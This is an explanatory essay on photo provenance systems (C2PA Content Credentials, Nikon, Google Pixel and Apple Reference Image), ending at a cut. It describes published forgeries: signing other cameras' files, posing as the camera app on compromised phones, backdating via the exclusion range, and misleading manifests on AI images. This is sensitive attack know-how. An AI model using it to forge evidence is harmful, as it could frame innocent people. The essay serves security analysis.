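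Google Photos checks and displays Content Credentials, and YouTube uses them to label videos as "captured with a camera". The label is only as reliable as the signing device. Buchanan (2026) got YouTube to apply it to a video that no camera had taken (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*).

When a platform strips the manifest from a photograph, it also deletes any location, time and thumbnail inside it. Advocates of provenance usually treat stripping as a fault to correct. If platforms start to preserve manifests, however, photographers who have relied on uploading to remove this data, perhaps without realising it, will lose that protection.

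### What a manifest can disclose

A manifest doesn't have to name the photographer or give her location. According to C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, an early document on possible harms, nobody has to supply sensitive information, and signers can be anonymous or use a pseudonym. A photographer who wants credit can add her name through a separate, optional specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets her prove control of a digital identity and state her role in making the picture.

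| Information | Must the manifest include it? | Can someone redact it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the signing camera or software | Yes | No |
| Hash of the image file | Yes | No |
| Whether the software created or opened the picture | Yes | No |
| Other edits | Not necessarily all | No |
| Trusted timestamp | No, but without one the record lapses with the certificate | Not by redaction |
| Camera settings and GPS position | No | Yes |
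| Thumbnail | No | Yes |
| Photographer's identity | No | Yes |

In practice, product designers decide whether to include most of the optional entries. C2PA strongly encourages them to give users control but doesn't require it. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, pointed out in September 2025 that C2PA products automatically generate and pass on many kinds of metadata, including precise locations and details about creators. It also warned that makers can override the privacy guidance.

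Redaction means removing an assertion from an earlier manifest. Redaction works because the signature covers only the hashes of the assertions. The agency's editor can delete the assertion with the woman's GPS position but leave its hash in the phone's claim, and the phone's signature remains valid. If the picture doesn't change, the editor's software adds an update manifest, which needs no new hash of the picture. Adobe's *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026), an open-source programming library, includes a worked example.

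The new manifest has to list every redaction by the label of the removed assertion, so a reader can see that the editor removed, say, metadata or a thumbnail, but not what it contained. This disclosure is fair to readers, but it may interest a hostile authority. A photographer who turns location off before she shoots leaves no such record.

The hash that remains in the claim can also reveal what was deleted. Suppose a police analyst suspects that the deleted position lies within a city 20 kilometres across. At a resolution of one metre, there are 20,000 × 20,000, or 400 million, possible positions. If the analyst can guess the rest of the assertion, an ordinary computer can hash every candidate within minutes to find the match. C2PA lets makers prevent this by hashing the assertion together with a salt of 16 or 32 random bytes, because even the shorter salt has too many possible values to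 try.

However, the salt helps only if it is removed too. C2PA allows an editor either to delete the whole assertion or to keep its labelled container and replace the contents with zeros. The salt is in the container's description, not its contents, so the specification's wording suggests that the second method leaves the salt where the analyst can use it. Deleting the whole assertion is safer. Cryptographers have also designed zero-knowledge proofs for hiding parts of a picture, which avoid this problem.

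Redaction changes only the copy that the editor redacts, so anyone who already has the woman's original still has her signed location. A soft binding, meaning a watermark or fingerprint, can also lead readers of the redacted copy back to that location if it still matches and a repository holds the older manifest. C2PA recommends that software add soft bindings only when users opt in, and that it tell them the risks of using repositories.

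### Google's one-use keys

A public key looks like random numbers, so it is less obviously private than a name or location. But pictures signed with the same key can be linked to each other, so Google uses each key and certificate for only one image.

Lynch and Hanna describe how this works on the Pixel 10. A security chip called the Titan M2 generates the key pair. The phone then asks Google's certificate authority for a certificate and supplies an attestation, which shows that the phone and its software are genuine and indicates how recent its security updates are. The user doesn't log in, because a login would create a record connecting her to her certificates. Google also says its certificate authorities don't log IP addresses or similar information that could connect her to them.

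From this, Lynch and Hanna conclude that neither Google nor other people could use the credentials to link a user's pictures. The claim about other people is largely convincing, since comparing public keys reveals nothing if no two are alike. But if a phone fetches certificates in batches, those in a batch must not share a distinctive issue time, or an observer could group them. The Pixel can also sign its own timestamps while offline, using a clock that its owner can't change. If every timestamp from one phone carried the same key, that key would link the pictures. Lynch and Hanna state the one-use rule for the keys that sign images but do not explain how it applies to timestamps.

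The claim about Google itself depends on the company following its own rule against logging, because an issuer can recognise every certificate it has issued, as Paquin observed of such designs in general. Without logs, Google should have nothing useful to look up, but outsiders can't check that it keeps none, and a government could order it to start. One-use keys also don't help if the police seize the phone with the original still on it, because that file contains the same certificate as the published picture.

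Google has promised not to record which certificates it gives to which Pixel, and this makes abuse harder to stop. If a thief broke into one phone and signed a thousand fakes, Google could refuse that phone new certificates, but it couldn't look up the old ones to revoke them. It would have to identify the fakes one at a time or revoke a larger group of certificates, including some attached to honest users' pictures.

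### The April 2026 analysis

The most thorough criticism of the standard comes from *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with the forensic analyst Neal Krawetz and a researcher from the US National Security Agency. The team read the specification, tested products and ran a formal analysis, in which software searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways an attacker could interfere. It found only two security claims in the standard:

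- Claim integrity: validators, the programs that check manifests, can detect tampering with the credentials.
- Weak file integrity: validators can detect changes to the parts of the file outside the exclusion range.

The researchers argue that a trustworthy system needs three more guarantees:

- Timestamp agreement: the camera and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- Validator consistency: validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
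- Strong file integrity: validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. The timestamp problem follows from the order of signing. The phone signs the claim, and a timestamp service then signs the phone's signature. Nothing the phone signed refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. An honest service certifies only the current time, so the attacker can make the protest picture look newer but not older, and only while the phone's certificate is valid. That could be enough to do harm, because if a June picture carries a September timestamp, a police spokesman can truthfully reply that nobody marched in September. The researchers propose putting timestamped evidence inside the signed data, which is roughly what Apple does with the first of its two tokens.

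The location problem is easier to exploit. The team took a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, which puts the GPS position in the exclusion range, and changed the position. A conforming validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The phone had complied with C2PA's rules, under which a signer isn't responsible for a position that appears only in the EXIF block. But few people who see a location next to a valid signature will know about this rule.

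Excluding the position does have a privacy benefit, because the woman can delete it without breaking the signature or leaving a redaction notice. But if she can remove a position without a trace, somebody else can insert one. The researchers would handle such deletions with additional signatures. C2PA's own redaction also protects the position against forgery, but it leaves a visible notice. That seems the better choice for most news photographs, though a photographer in danger should leave location off.

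C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates, for privacy reasons. The standard only permits asking an online service about a particular certificate. The service could learn which pictures a viewer is examining, and would learn the exact picture if each certificate were used only once. The researchers recommend revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. A viewer who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which entry interests her. This is a good argument, although lists could become very long if every picture has its own certificate.

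Skipping the check affects what validators report. More than six months after Nikon revoked its certificate, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's conformance programme wouldn't necessarily catch such differences, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine their source code.

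Genuine pictures can also fail verification. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute the failure to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential can lapse while they still have to keep the record it supports. A trusted timestamp keeps a manifest valid after its certificate expires, but the C2PA specification only recommends getting one.

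The verdict that C2PA fails at all five goals is harsher than the evidence for each one supports. In February 2026 the same team, announcing a talk on *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, still credited the standard with making assertions tamper-evident. By April it was counting attackers who can rewrite a manifest and sign it again with a stolen key, although validators should reject such a key. Without a stolen key, the two basic guarantees largely hold, and an attacker can exploit only the timestamp, the excluded parts of the file and disagreements between validators. Those weaknesses are serious enough to support the team's advice not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

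C2PA appears not to have published a reply. According to the researchers, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 lets signers state which version of the rules a manifest follows, which probably addresses the researchers' complaint that manifests didn't show this. Signers don't have to state the version, however, and validators may ignore it.

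### A valid record on an AI picture

All of these attacks interfere with a record or with the way software checks it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, shows that a forger can also omit a fact without doing either. The researchers generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and hid a 256-bit watermark in each to mark it as synthetic. They then signed each image twice, once with a manifest disclosing that an AI model had created it and once with a manifest that described a human edit in a program called PhotoEditor and left out the field for the image's source.

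Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks for all 500 images. The team submitted one image to the public Content Credentials Verify website with each manifest. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest, but showed a human edit and no mention of AI when it carried the misleading one. The watermark was in the pixels both times, but the site doesn't check for watermarks.

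The site did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. They argue, plausibly, that a certificate from a recognised program would remove the warning, but they didn't test this. Their misleading manifest may also break C2PA's rules. Since version 2.1, a standard manifest must record whether the software created or opened the picture, and C2PA's guidance asks for a source type if the software created it. The manifest printed in the paper lists only an edit. A forger can probably get round this by opening the AI image in an ordinary editing program, which would truthfully record that it opened a file of unknown origin. A careful reader would notice that the history doesn't begin with a camera, but many readers will see only that the credentials are valid.

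As a remedy, the researchers propose reading the manifest and the watermark together and raising an alarm if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest doesn't. They counted a watermark as present if software recovered at least 75% of its bits. In images without a watermark, the average was 50%, the rate expected from guessing. To imitate ordinary handling, they made three altered versions of every marked image: one compressed, one cropped and one put through a simulated screenshot. The software recovered at least 90% of the bits in every version. The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

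Every test image came from an AI model, so that perfect score is little evidence of how the check would perform on real photographs. An untouched photograph is very unlikely to be flagged by accident. If its 256 bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance of 75% matching would be below one in a trillion. The greater risk is with real photographs that someone has edited slightly with an AI tool. When Ro Khanna used AI to cover the family photos in his Thanksgiving picture, the tool left a watermark even though the scene was real. If his editing program had signed the picture without mentioning AI, the joint check would have classed it as an "authenticated fake", the researchers' name for such contradictions.

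The check also depends on AI companies adding watermarks. A survey that the researchers cite found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. If a forger uses one of the other generators or removes the watermark, the check has no contradiction to detect.

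## Forged signatures on Nikon cameras and Pixel phones

The researchers who put misleading manifests on AI images had to use a homemade certificate, which the checking website didn't recognise. A forger who gets a genuine camera to sign the image avoids that problem. Adam Horshack, a photographer, did this with a Nikon camera in September 2025, and David Buchanan, a security researcher, did it with Google's Pixel phones in August 2026, both without stealing a key. *Signing Right Away* points out that signing software on an ordinary device can verify only the pixels it receives, not where they came from. Nikon and Google therefore both relied on the rest of the device to supply only real photographs.

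### The Nikon that signed another camera's picture

Nikon added signing to its Z6III in firmware version 2.00. Photographers requested a certificate through the company's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon called the function a beta, but it was open to the public.

The Z6III also has a multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture and can use a raw file already on the memory card as the first shot. Horshack turned on signing in one of his two Z6IIIs and used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then had the signing camera blend that file with a new shot taken with the lens cap on. Everything visible in the result came from the camera without signing, but the picture carried a valid signature and passed the check on the public verification website. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security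 Vulnerability* (2025) notes that he had not broken the cryptography. Nikon had presumably assumed that any picture reaching the signing step had come through that camera's own lens, but an ordinary menu option let Horshack include an image from another camera.

That picture was still a photograph of a screen. Later in the month, Horshack converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* includes his account, which describes the result as an exact digital copy of the source. Its colours were wrong only because he hadn't yet written a proper colour conversion. A finished version would have had none of the reflections or pixel patterns that can give away a photographed screen.

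Published accounts disagree about when this happened. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for a rival authentication system, cites an advisory on the flaw from August 2024, a year before the camera could sign anything. Nikon's email to users, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), is more reliable. Nikon wrote that it released the firmware on 27 August 2025 and confirmed the problem on 4 September. Horshack's report had appeared on 3 September in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), and Nikon had suspended the service by 5 September.

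Sources differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. In its email, from about 19 September, Nikon said it would invalidate every certificate issued so far. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* puts the revocation in November. But PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's pictures already failed when he forced the software to check for revocation, so Nikon had probably revoked at least some certificates by then.

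After Nikon suspended the service, cameras that already held a certificate could still sign photos as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud, which would have deleted the certificate. Revoking the certificates should have made those signatures worthless, but verification tools didn't check for revocation by default. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change this, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

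PetaPixel suggested that the camera could either reject unsigned files in multiple exposure mode or refuse to sign multiple exposures at all. Stout reports that the service had still not returned in December 2026. Both repairs seem simple, so the delay may mean that Nikon found more to fix.

### The Pixel that signed whatever it received

Google's phones were harder to attack. The Pixel 10's camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme defines, and even an intruder with full control of the operating system can't copy its private keys out of the security chip.

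Buchanan didn't need to copy the keys. The chip signs data for the camera app, but it can't check the data against the scene, and it depends on the operating system to control which app can use which key. An intruder who controls the operating system can pose as the camera app and submit an AI image, which the chip then signs with a genuine key certified by Google. Locking the key inside the chip forces a forger to keep using a compromised phone, but it doesn't limit what he can sign with it.

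Attestation should prevent this by denying certificates to compromised phones. If an owner replaces the operating system in the usual way, the phone's report shows that its startup software is unlocked, and Google refuses to issue certificates. But an exploit uses a bug to take control of a phone that has already started normally. The startup software is still genuine and the latest update is still installed, so the report is accurate and Google's servers issue the certificates.

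Google's design therefore assumes that nobody else controls a phone with genuine, recently updated software. Lynch and Hanna acknowledged in 2025 that any claim is secure only if the app and operating system are intact and up to date. Buchanan argues that updates can't guarantee that the software is intact. When he published, anyone could download an exploit for fully updated Pixels, and he thinks AI models have helped people find such bugs faster than Google can ship fixes. He had first used a physical attack on the phone's hardware, and updates mostly can't fix that kind of weakness in phones already sold. He concludes that signing on Android is beyond realistic repair. That may be a little too strong, since the same attack stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after an update.

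Buchanan says he reported the weaknesses to the affected companies at least 90 days before publishing. On the day his article appeared, YouTube's "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his demonstration video. He assumed somebody at Google had removed the label by hand, and he replaced the video with another. Google doesn't appear to have announced anything broader, such as a mass revocation.

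A compromised phone can also produce a misleading date. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a signed picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan edited the numbers in after the draw. The timestamp service worked correctly, but he abused C2PA's exclusion range so that the signature did not protect the picture, and none of the checking tools he could find flagged anything unusual. He recommends that C2PA specify which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce the list. Until it does, a policeman with a compromised phone could fake a picture of the man in the green jacket filling bottles with petrol and make it appear to date from the day before the protest.

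### Photographing a screen

Recapture needs no break-in, since the forger only has to photograph a false picture with a genuine camera. In May 2011, after an earlier Nikon authentication system had been cracked, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* suggested pointing the camera at a high-resolution display. YouTube now warns about recapture, which it calls "air-gapping", on the help page for its camera label. It leaves detection to the camera makers and says that their methods may vary in quality for now.

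In a recapture, the viewer wrongly assumes that the light entering the lens came from the scene in the picture. Better protection for keys and operating systems may make recapture more common. Before Apple released its system, Buchanan predicted that the company's control over both hardware and software would push forgers towards photographing screens.

Sony has the best-known countermeasure. Its cameras record depth information when a picture is taken, and its Camera Verify service uses this to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. The check would probably stop a casual forger with a laptop and a tripod. It also suits news photography fairly well, because most news pictures show people and streets rather than flat subjects such as documents or murals.

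However, Stout writes that the system may be unable to decide in some conditions. Depth is generally harder to measure from far away, so a photographer watching a police line from a distant roof may get no result. Viewers should treat a missing result as no information, but some will take it as a sign of fakery. Individual photographers also can't use the service for video, which Sony added in March 2026 for news organisations only.

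A positive result proves only that the subject had depth. Sony acknowledges that its report doesn't verify what a photograph is claimed to show. The check also depends on the depth data being genuine. An intruder who could feed false pixels into a camera might also be able to feed in matching depth data, unless the maker protected the two separately.

### Who can use the doubt

If the protest picture is a forgery, the man in the green jacket can now cite these demonstrations to explain its valid signature. The policeman can also cite them to claim that a real photograph of him breaking a marcher's arm is forged.

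A court would still want a reason to doubt the particular picture. If it came from a Z6III, the man could cite Nikon's written statement that the credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". If it came from a Pixel, he would need evidence that somebody had compromised that phone. The phone may well belong to his accuser, and an exploit may leave few traces.

Outside court, many people will never hear about the flaw. An employer who sees "captured with a camera" beside a video has no reason to look for Buchanan's article, and one who checks carefully may still get the wrong answer from a validator that ignores revocations. The forged signature will therefore still convince most such people. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that people may trust false pictures and dismiss real ones. When viewers know different things, some may trust a photograph that others dismiss.

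Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, argued over whether an imperfect mark does more harm than good. One estimated that signing would defeat 99.9% of malicious users and pointed out that locks are useful even though people can pick them. Others replied that people learn to trust a mark that is nearly always right, which makes the rare forgery more convincing. The 99.9% is a guess, but the lock argument is good for everyday hoaxes, whose makers give up easily. It is weaker for a picture that could send someone to prison, because its forger will go to more trouble.

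Forgers with money and patience are also the most likely to have an exploit that nobody else knows about. Buchanan points out that governments and companies that break into phones for investigators keep private stocks of exploits. A secret exploit helps mostly with false accusations. Suppose a police force uses one to sign a false picture of the man throwing a bottle. The public trusts the signature because ordinary people can't forge it, and he has no published flaw to cite. The exploit is much less useful for denying a real picture of the force's own violence, because the force would have to reveal it to prove that such signatures can be forged.

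Publishing the flaw takes away much of this advantage, but it also lets less skilled forgers use the flaw until the maker repairs it. One commenter suggested that somebody could run a website that uses compromised phones to sign customers' images, so the customers wouldn't need phones of their own. Someone the police want to frame is still probably safer if everyone knows about the flaw than if only the police do.

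A viewer who suspects a particular forger should also consider how often that forger's fakes are signed. If a fifth of real photographs are signed but the police sign all their forgeries, a signature divides the odds that a picture is real rather than a police forgery by five. A police force with a secret exploit can rely on most viewers not to reason this way.

### Revoking honest photographers' pictures

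Suppose the woman had photographed the protest with a Z6III on 1 September 2025. Her picture would have been real and correctly signed, but within three weeks Nikon would have told her that the picture's credentials proved nothing. Signing the file again would not help, because a new signature would show only that the file existed on the later date. She would still have the raw file and her own testimony, as photographers did before cameras could sign pictures.

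Her picture may even look less trustworthy than one that was never signed. If a validator reported its signature as invalid without mentioning the revocation, as Verifieddit did with the pug picture, a reader could easily conclude that someone had altered it. A validator that ignores revocation would accept her picture, but it would also accept the pug picture. Cryptography can't distinguish the two, because real Nikon cameras made both signatures.

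C2PA's security guidance describes a narrower form of revocation, which can reject some signatures and not others according to their timestamps. If a thief steals a key in June, the maker can reject signatures from June onwards and still accept those from May. This could not have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw had been there since signing began. It would also be difficult to use against a secret exploit, since the maker may not know when anyone first used the exploit.

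Nikon's revocation affected a few weeks of pictures by early users of one camera model. A similar revocation at Google could affect far more, because the Pixel 10 signs by default. The affected pictures would include millions of family snapshots and some that people needed as evidence. Apple can instead revoke a single photograph, but somebody first has to discover that it is false.

Mass revocation also restores deniability to people in genuine pictures, whether or not they deserve it. A teacher whose former partner holds a signed intimate photograph of her could again say that it is fake, and he could no longer use the signature to prove her wrong. A policeman could likewise deny a genuine picture of his violence. A government embarrassed by authentic pictures might be able to trigger a revocation deliberately. If it had a secret exploit for the cameras that took them, it could publish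 the exploit anonymously and wait for the maker to revoke the certificates.

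## Apple's Reference Image from sensor to signed picture

Buchanan could forge pictures on a Pixel because its security chip signs whatever the camera app sends it. On the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the image sensor itself signs the pixels, before the operating system receives them. Apple announced this feature, Apple Reference Image, on 9 September 2026, promising that users can "prove the authenticity of a photo" (Apple, 2026). It published a description of the design six days later.

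The owner must turn the feature on in the phone's settings and then choose Reference mode in the camera app. The mode works only with the main camera, whose new sensor can sign every pixel it records, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports. The phone also has an ultra-wide camera and a telephoto camera with 8x optical zoom, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), but neither can take Reference Images. A photographer who wants a signed close-up while keeping her distance from the police must therefore use digital zoom, which only enlarges part of the picture.

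### Making the digital negative

The sensor generates its key pair when it first starts up on the factory line, and Apple then certifies the public key, according to Gregory, whom the company briefed before the launch. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, has its own key. Rechsteiner (2026), writing for the Swiss news site macprime, adds that the factory links the two keys in a record for that phone. Apple can use this record to check that both signatures came from the same phone, so a forger can't combine one phone's sensor with another's security chip.

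When the woman at the protest selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts. The sensor runs its own small program, called firmware, which can normally adjust the pixels. In Reference mode, the hardware prevents the firmware from changing them and makes the sensor sign them immediately after capture. This would have stopped Horshack's trick with the Nikon, because the sensor has no step for blending in a file from a memory card.

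The sensor signs the raw pixels *P* together with its own metadata *M* and the latest timestamp token *T₁*. The Secure Enclave then countersigns, adding the metadata *N* that comes from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom. In simplified form:

σ₁ = Sign(sk_sensor, H(P, M, T₁))

σ₂ = Sign(sk_enclave, H(σ₁, N))

The phone saves all this in DNG, a common format for raw photographs. Apple calls the file a digital negative, after the film negatives that people used to check when they doubted a print. The phone stores it alongside an ordinary photo of the same scene, which the woman can edit as usual. She can keep the negative undeveloped for as long as she likes, or pass it on that way.

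### How closely Apple can prove the time

The token that the sensor signs proves the earliest possible time of capture, and a second token, which the phone requests after the shot, proves the latest. To prove anything about the picture, the second token has to refer to it, normally by including its hash. If the tokens carry the times *t₁* and *t₂*, the time of capture *t* satisfies

t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

The length of this window is the age of the first token plus the wait for the second. If the phone fetched a token exactly every 15 minutes, the average interval Apple states, the latest token would be seven and a half minutes old on average. With a good connection, the second would arrive almost immediately.

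Suppose the woman photographs the police charge at 14:12 on 1 December 2026.

| Situation | First token | Second token | Proven window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good connection | 14:05 | 14:12 | 7 minutes |
| Authorities shut the network from 09:00 to 21:20 | 08:50 | 21:20 | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| The same, and the first token fails its check | 31 March 2026 | 21:20 | About 8 months |

Rechsteiner reports that Apple uses the date in the last row as a fallback when it can't verify the first token, because Reference Image did not exist before then.

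A long window also hides the order of events. If the network is down and the woman photographs a marcher throwing a bottle at 14:20, that picture may have the same window as her picture of the charge. The tokens then can't show whether the bottle or the charge came first, which a court may want to know. The phone's ordinary clock would show which picture came first, but the phone's owner can change it.

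An intruder who controls the phone can discard new tokens or delay the request for the second one. Doing so widens the window, but the true time still falls inside it. Buchanan's backdated lottery ticket therefore shouldn't be possible with a Reference Image.

The window also limits how long a forger has to prepare a false scene. A convincing fake of today's protest needs the right weather, police vehicles and banners. If the window is seven minutes, the forger has to invent the scene, display it and photograph it in that time, which is hard unless he prepared most of it in advance. With twelve hours, he can copy the details from the evening news, and he can get that much time by switching the phone to flight mode before the protest. Honest photographers get the same wide window when a government cuts the network, so their pictures will be easier to doubt in the places where people most need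 them.

### Development on Apple's servers

Software has to convert a digital negative into a viewable picture. Each pixel in a typical sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Tone mapping then fits the sensor's wide range of brightness into the narrower range of a screen, and compression makes the file smaller. Each step changes the data, so the sensor's signature can't cover the finished picture, and somebody has to vouch for the conversion.

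The woman can do this step later or skip it. If she wants a finished Reference Image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple originally built for AI requests too complex for a phone, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. The upload also contains the time window and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers, according to a privacy notice from a test version of the software described in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026).

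The servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone. They then develop the negative into a JPEG with as little processing as possible, give it a unique ID and sign it with Apple's own key. The signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, and a forger would have to break both. Quantum computers could break RSA-3072, but cryptographers designed ML-DSA-87 to withstand them.

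The finished picture sits beside the ordinary one in the phone's photo library. If the woman erases the man in the green jacket from her ordinary photo, he remains in the Reference Image. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless she restores it. If she expects a court case, she should keep the negative, because an expert would need it to check how Apple's servers developed that picture.

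Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, wondered on launch day why Reference Image needs a server when the phone develops ordinary photos without one. Apple answers that its servers remain trustworthy even if someone has taken over the phone. Another reason is that a lasting key for each phone would allow its pictures to be linked to one another. If all phones held the same key instead, a thief who extracted it from one phone could forge pictures from any iPhone. Keeping the shared key on a server avoids both problems, as do Google's one-use keys.

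### Fraud scores and revocation

A thief might still extract a key from a sensor and use it to sign invented raw data. Apple's servers therefore also run a neural network that scores whether the data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Real sensors have random noise and slight differences in sensitivity from pixel to pixel, which an AI image would have to imitate. Apple keeps the details of the model secret, which Gregory thinks is defensible because forgers could use them to design fakes that pass.

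Apple scores each picture and also keeps a running score for each sensor. An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose genuine pictures score 0 on average and forged ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Apple flags single pictures that score below −3, it wrongly flags about one genuine picture in 740 and catches only 2% of forgeries. But if one sensor has signed *n* pictures, the standard deviation of their average score is

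1 / √n

For 25 pictures this is 0.2. Apple can then flag any sensor whose average falls below −0.6, which is just as unlikely to happen by chance, and catch about 98% of the sensors that produce only forgeries.

A running score therefore works well against somebody who sells forged pictures in bulk, but it does little against a police force that forges one picture to convict one man, particularly if an officer takes hundreds of genuine pictures with the same phone. The individual score would have to catch that forgery, and how well it does so isn't public.

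If Apple suspects a sensor, it can refuse to sign further pictures from it and revoke earlier ones. It can also revoke a single picture, and TechSpot reports that it doesn't need to see the picture to do so. Apple's honest customers are much better protected against other customers' frauds than Nikon's were, because Nikon had to withdraw trust from every customer who had used its system.

Revoking a whole sensor can still harm an honest person. If a thief steals the woman's phone and uses it for forgeries, revoking its sensor could also remove the proof from her earlier pictures of the protest. Damage might also make a sensor behave oddly and look fraudulent. Apple could limit the harm by revoking only pictures from after the theft, if it knows when the theft happened and the time windows are narrow enough.

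### Testing the first two requirements

Apple set three requirements for the system, which it calls semantic authenticity, resilience to compromise and privacy preservation. The third includes unlinkability for outsiders.

Semantic authenticity requires that a Reference Image faithfully show what the sensor captured and that the public be able to verify how the raw pixels became a viewable picture. The sensor's signature largely satisfies the first requirement. Apple addresses the second by letting experts inspect the software on its servers and, according to Rechsteiner, by recording every production version in a tamper-evident log. Experts can therefore check the method Apple applies to all pictures. To check the result for one picture, they also need its negative, which the photographer may have deleted, or may not want to share because her phone's own keys signed it.

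Some of the metadata deserves less trust than the pixels. Gregory notes that the zoom and exposure values come from software, and a security chip's signature doesn't make them correct. Apple regards the metadata as protected from compromised software and stresses that it can't alter the pixels. But if an intruder managed to supply a false focal length, an expert who used it to estimate how far the man in the green jacket stood from the police could get the distance wrong.

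In the same document, Apple also describes a more ambitious goal, that viewers can trust the picture to match "the scene that was actually photographed". The sensor can't guarantee this, because it records a street shown on a screen just as it would record a real one. For the same reason, the promise in the launch announcement is too strong unless "authenticity" means only that an iPhone recorded the picture.

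Resilience to compromise means that a forger can't defeat the system by tampering with the sensor, by common cryptographic attacks or by taking over the phone's software, and that Apple can revoke any forgeries that appear anyway. A forger who takes over the software, as Buchanan did, gains very little, because he still can't make the sensor sign pixels it didn't record. He would have to extract the sensor's key or feed false signals into the sensor chip ahead of the signing circuit. Either would probably require expensive laboratory work on a phone that sells for at least $1,199. A dishonest employee might find it cheaper to get the factory to certify a key that doesn't belong to a sensor.

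Apple's own signing key is a more valuable target. Anyone who stole it could sign any JPEG without owning an iPhone, and every Reference Image would come under suspicion. Apple's records of the pictures it has signed might help it tell genuine pictures from forgeries, but viewers would have to trust Apple's judgment.

Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on the system in its first eleven weeks on sale. That is encouraging but not strong evidence that the system is secure. Horshack broke Nikon's system within about a week of its release, but nearly a year passed before Buchanan published his attack on the Pixel 10's signatures.

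### Protecting pixels inside the phone

*Signing Right Away*, the design from October 2025, starts from the same concern as Apple but doesn't need a company's servers. It points out that most phones and cameras send pixels from the sensor to the processor without encryption or authentication. Shops openly sell adapters that convert a computer's video output into the signal this connection uses. A forger could plug in a laptop in place of the sensor, and the device would process and sign the laptop's images as if its own sensor had captured them.

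In *Signing Right Away*, the sensor and the phone's main chip first verify each other's identity. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds an authentication code computed with a secret key that both chips store. A counter stops anyone from resending an old frame. An isolated part of the main chip checks the code, develops the picture and signs the finished JPEG with a C2PA manifest.

The authentication code proves less than the signature from Apple's sensor. The main chip can rely on the code, but nobody else can, because the main chip has the same key and could have computed the code itself. Outsiders therefore have to trust the isolated software on the phone. If that software has a bug, a forger may be able to use it to sign anything. Apple's servers can check the sensor's signature without relying on the phone's processor.

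| | Signing after ordinary processing | *Signing Right Away* | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where protection starts | After the phone has processed the picture | On the connection from the sensor | Inside the sensor |
| Where the picture is developed | The phone's ordinary software | An isolated part of the phone's main chip | Apple's servers |
| Laptop connected in place of the sensor | The phone signs the fake | The phone rejects the fake | Apple rejects the fake |
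| Intruder controls the operating system | He can get fakes signed | He also has to break the isolated software | He also has to break the sensor or Apple's servers |
| Company server needed to finish each picture | No | No | Yes |

*Signing Right Away* is still mostly a plan. Its prototype joined a small camera module to a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and tested only the authentication of the camera's signal. The chip needed about ten million clock cycles to compute the code for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. Video at 30 frames a second would need

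10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second

which was more than the prototype could manage. Still photographs are less urgent but much larger. A 48-megapixel picture has about 20 times as many pixels, so the same circuit would need roughly 200 million cycles, or two seconds at 100 megahertz. Fast signing therefore needs dedicated hardware, which probably explains why Apple introduced Reference Image with a new sensor instead of a software update for older phones.

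A design without servers would let a photographer finish and check a signed picture during a network shutdown, and any manufacturer could adopt it. Apple's design requires a connection but is harder to defeat from inside the phone. For a picture that might send somebody to prison, the added security is probably worth waiting for a connection, provided that people are willing to trust Apple.

### Relying on Apple

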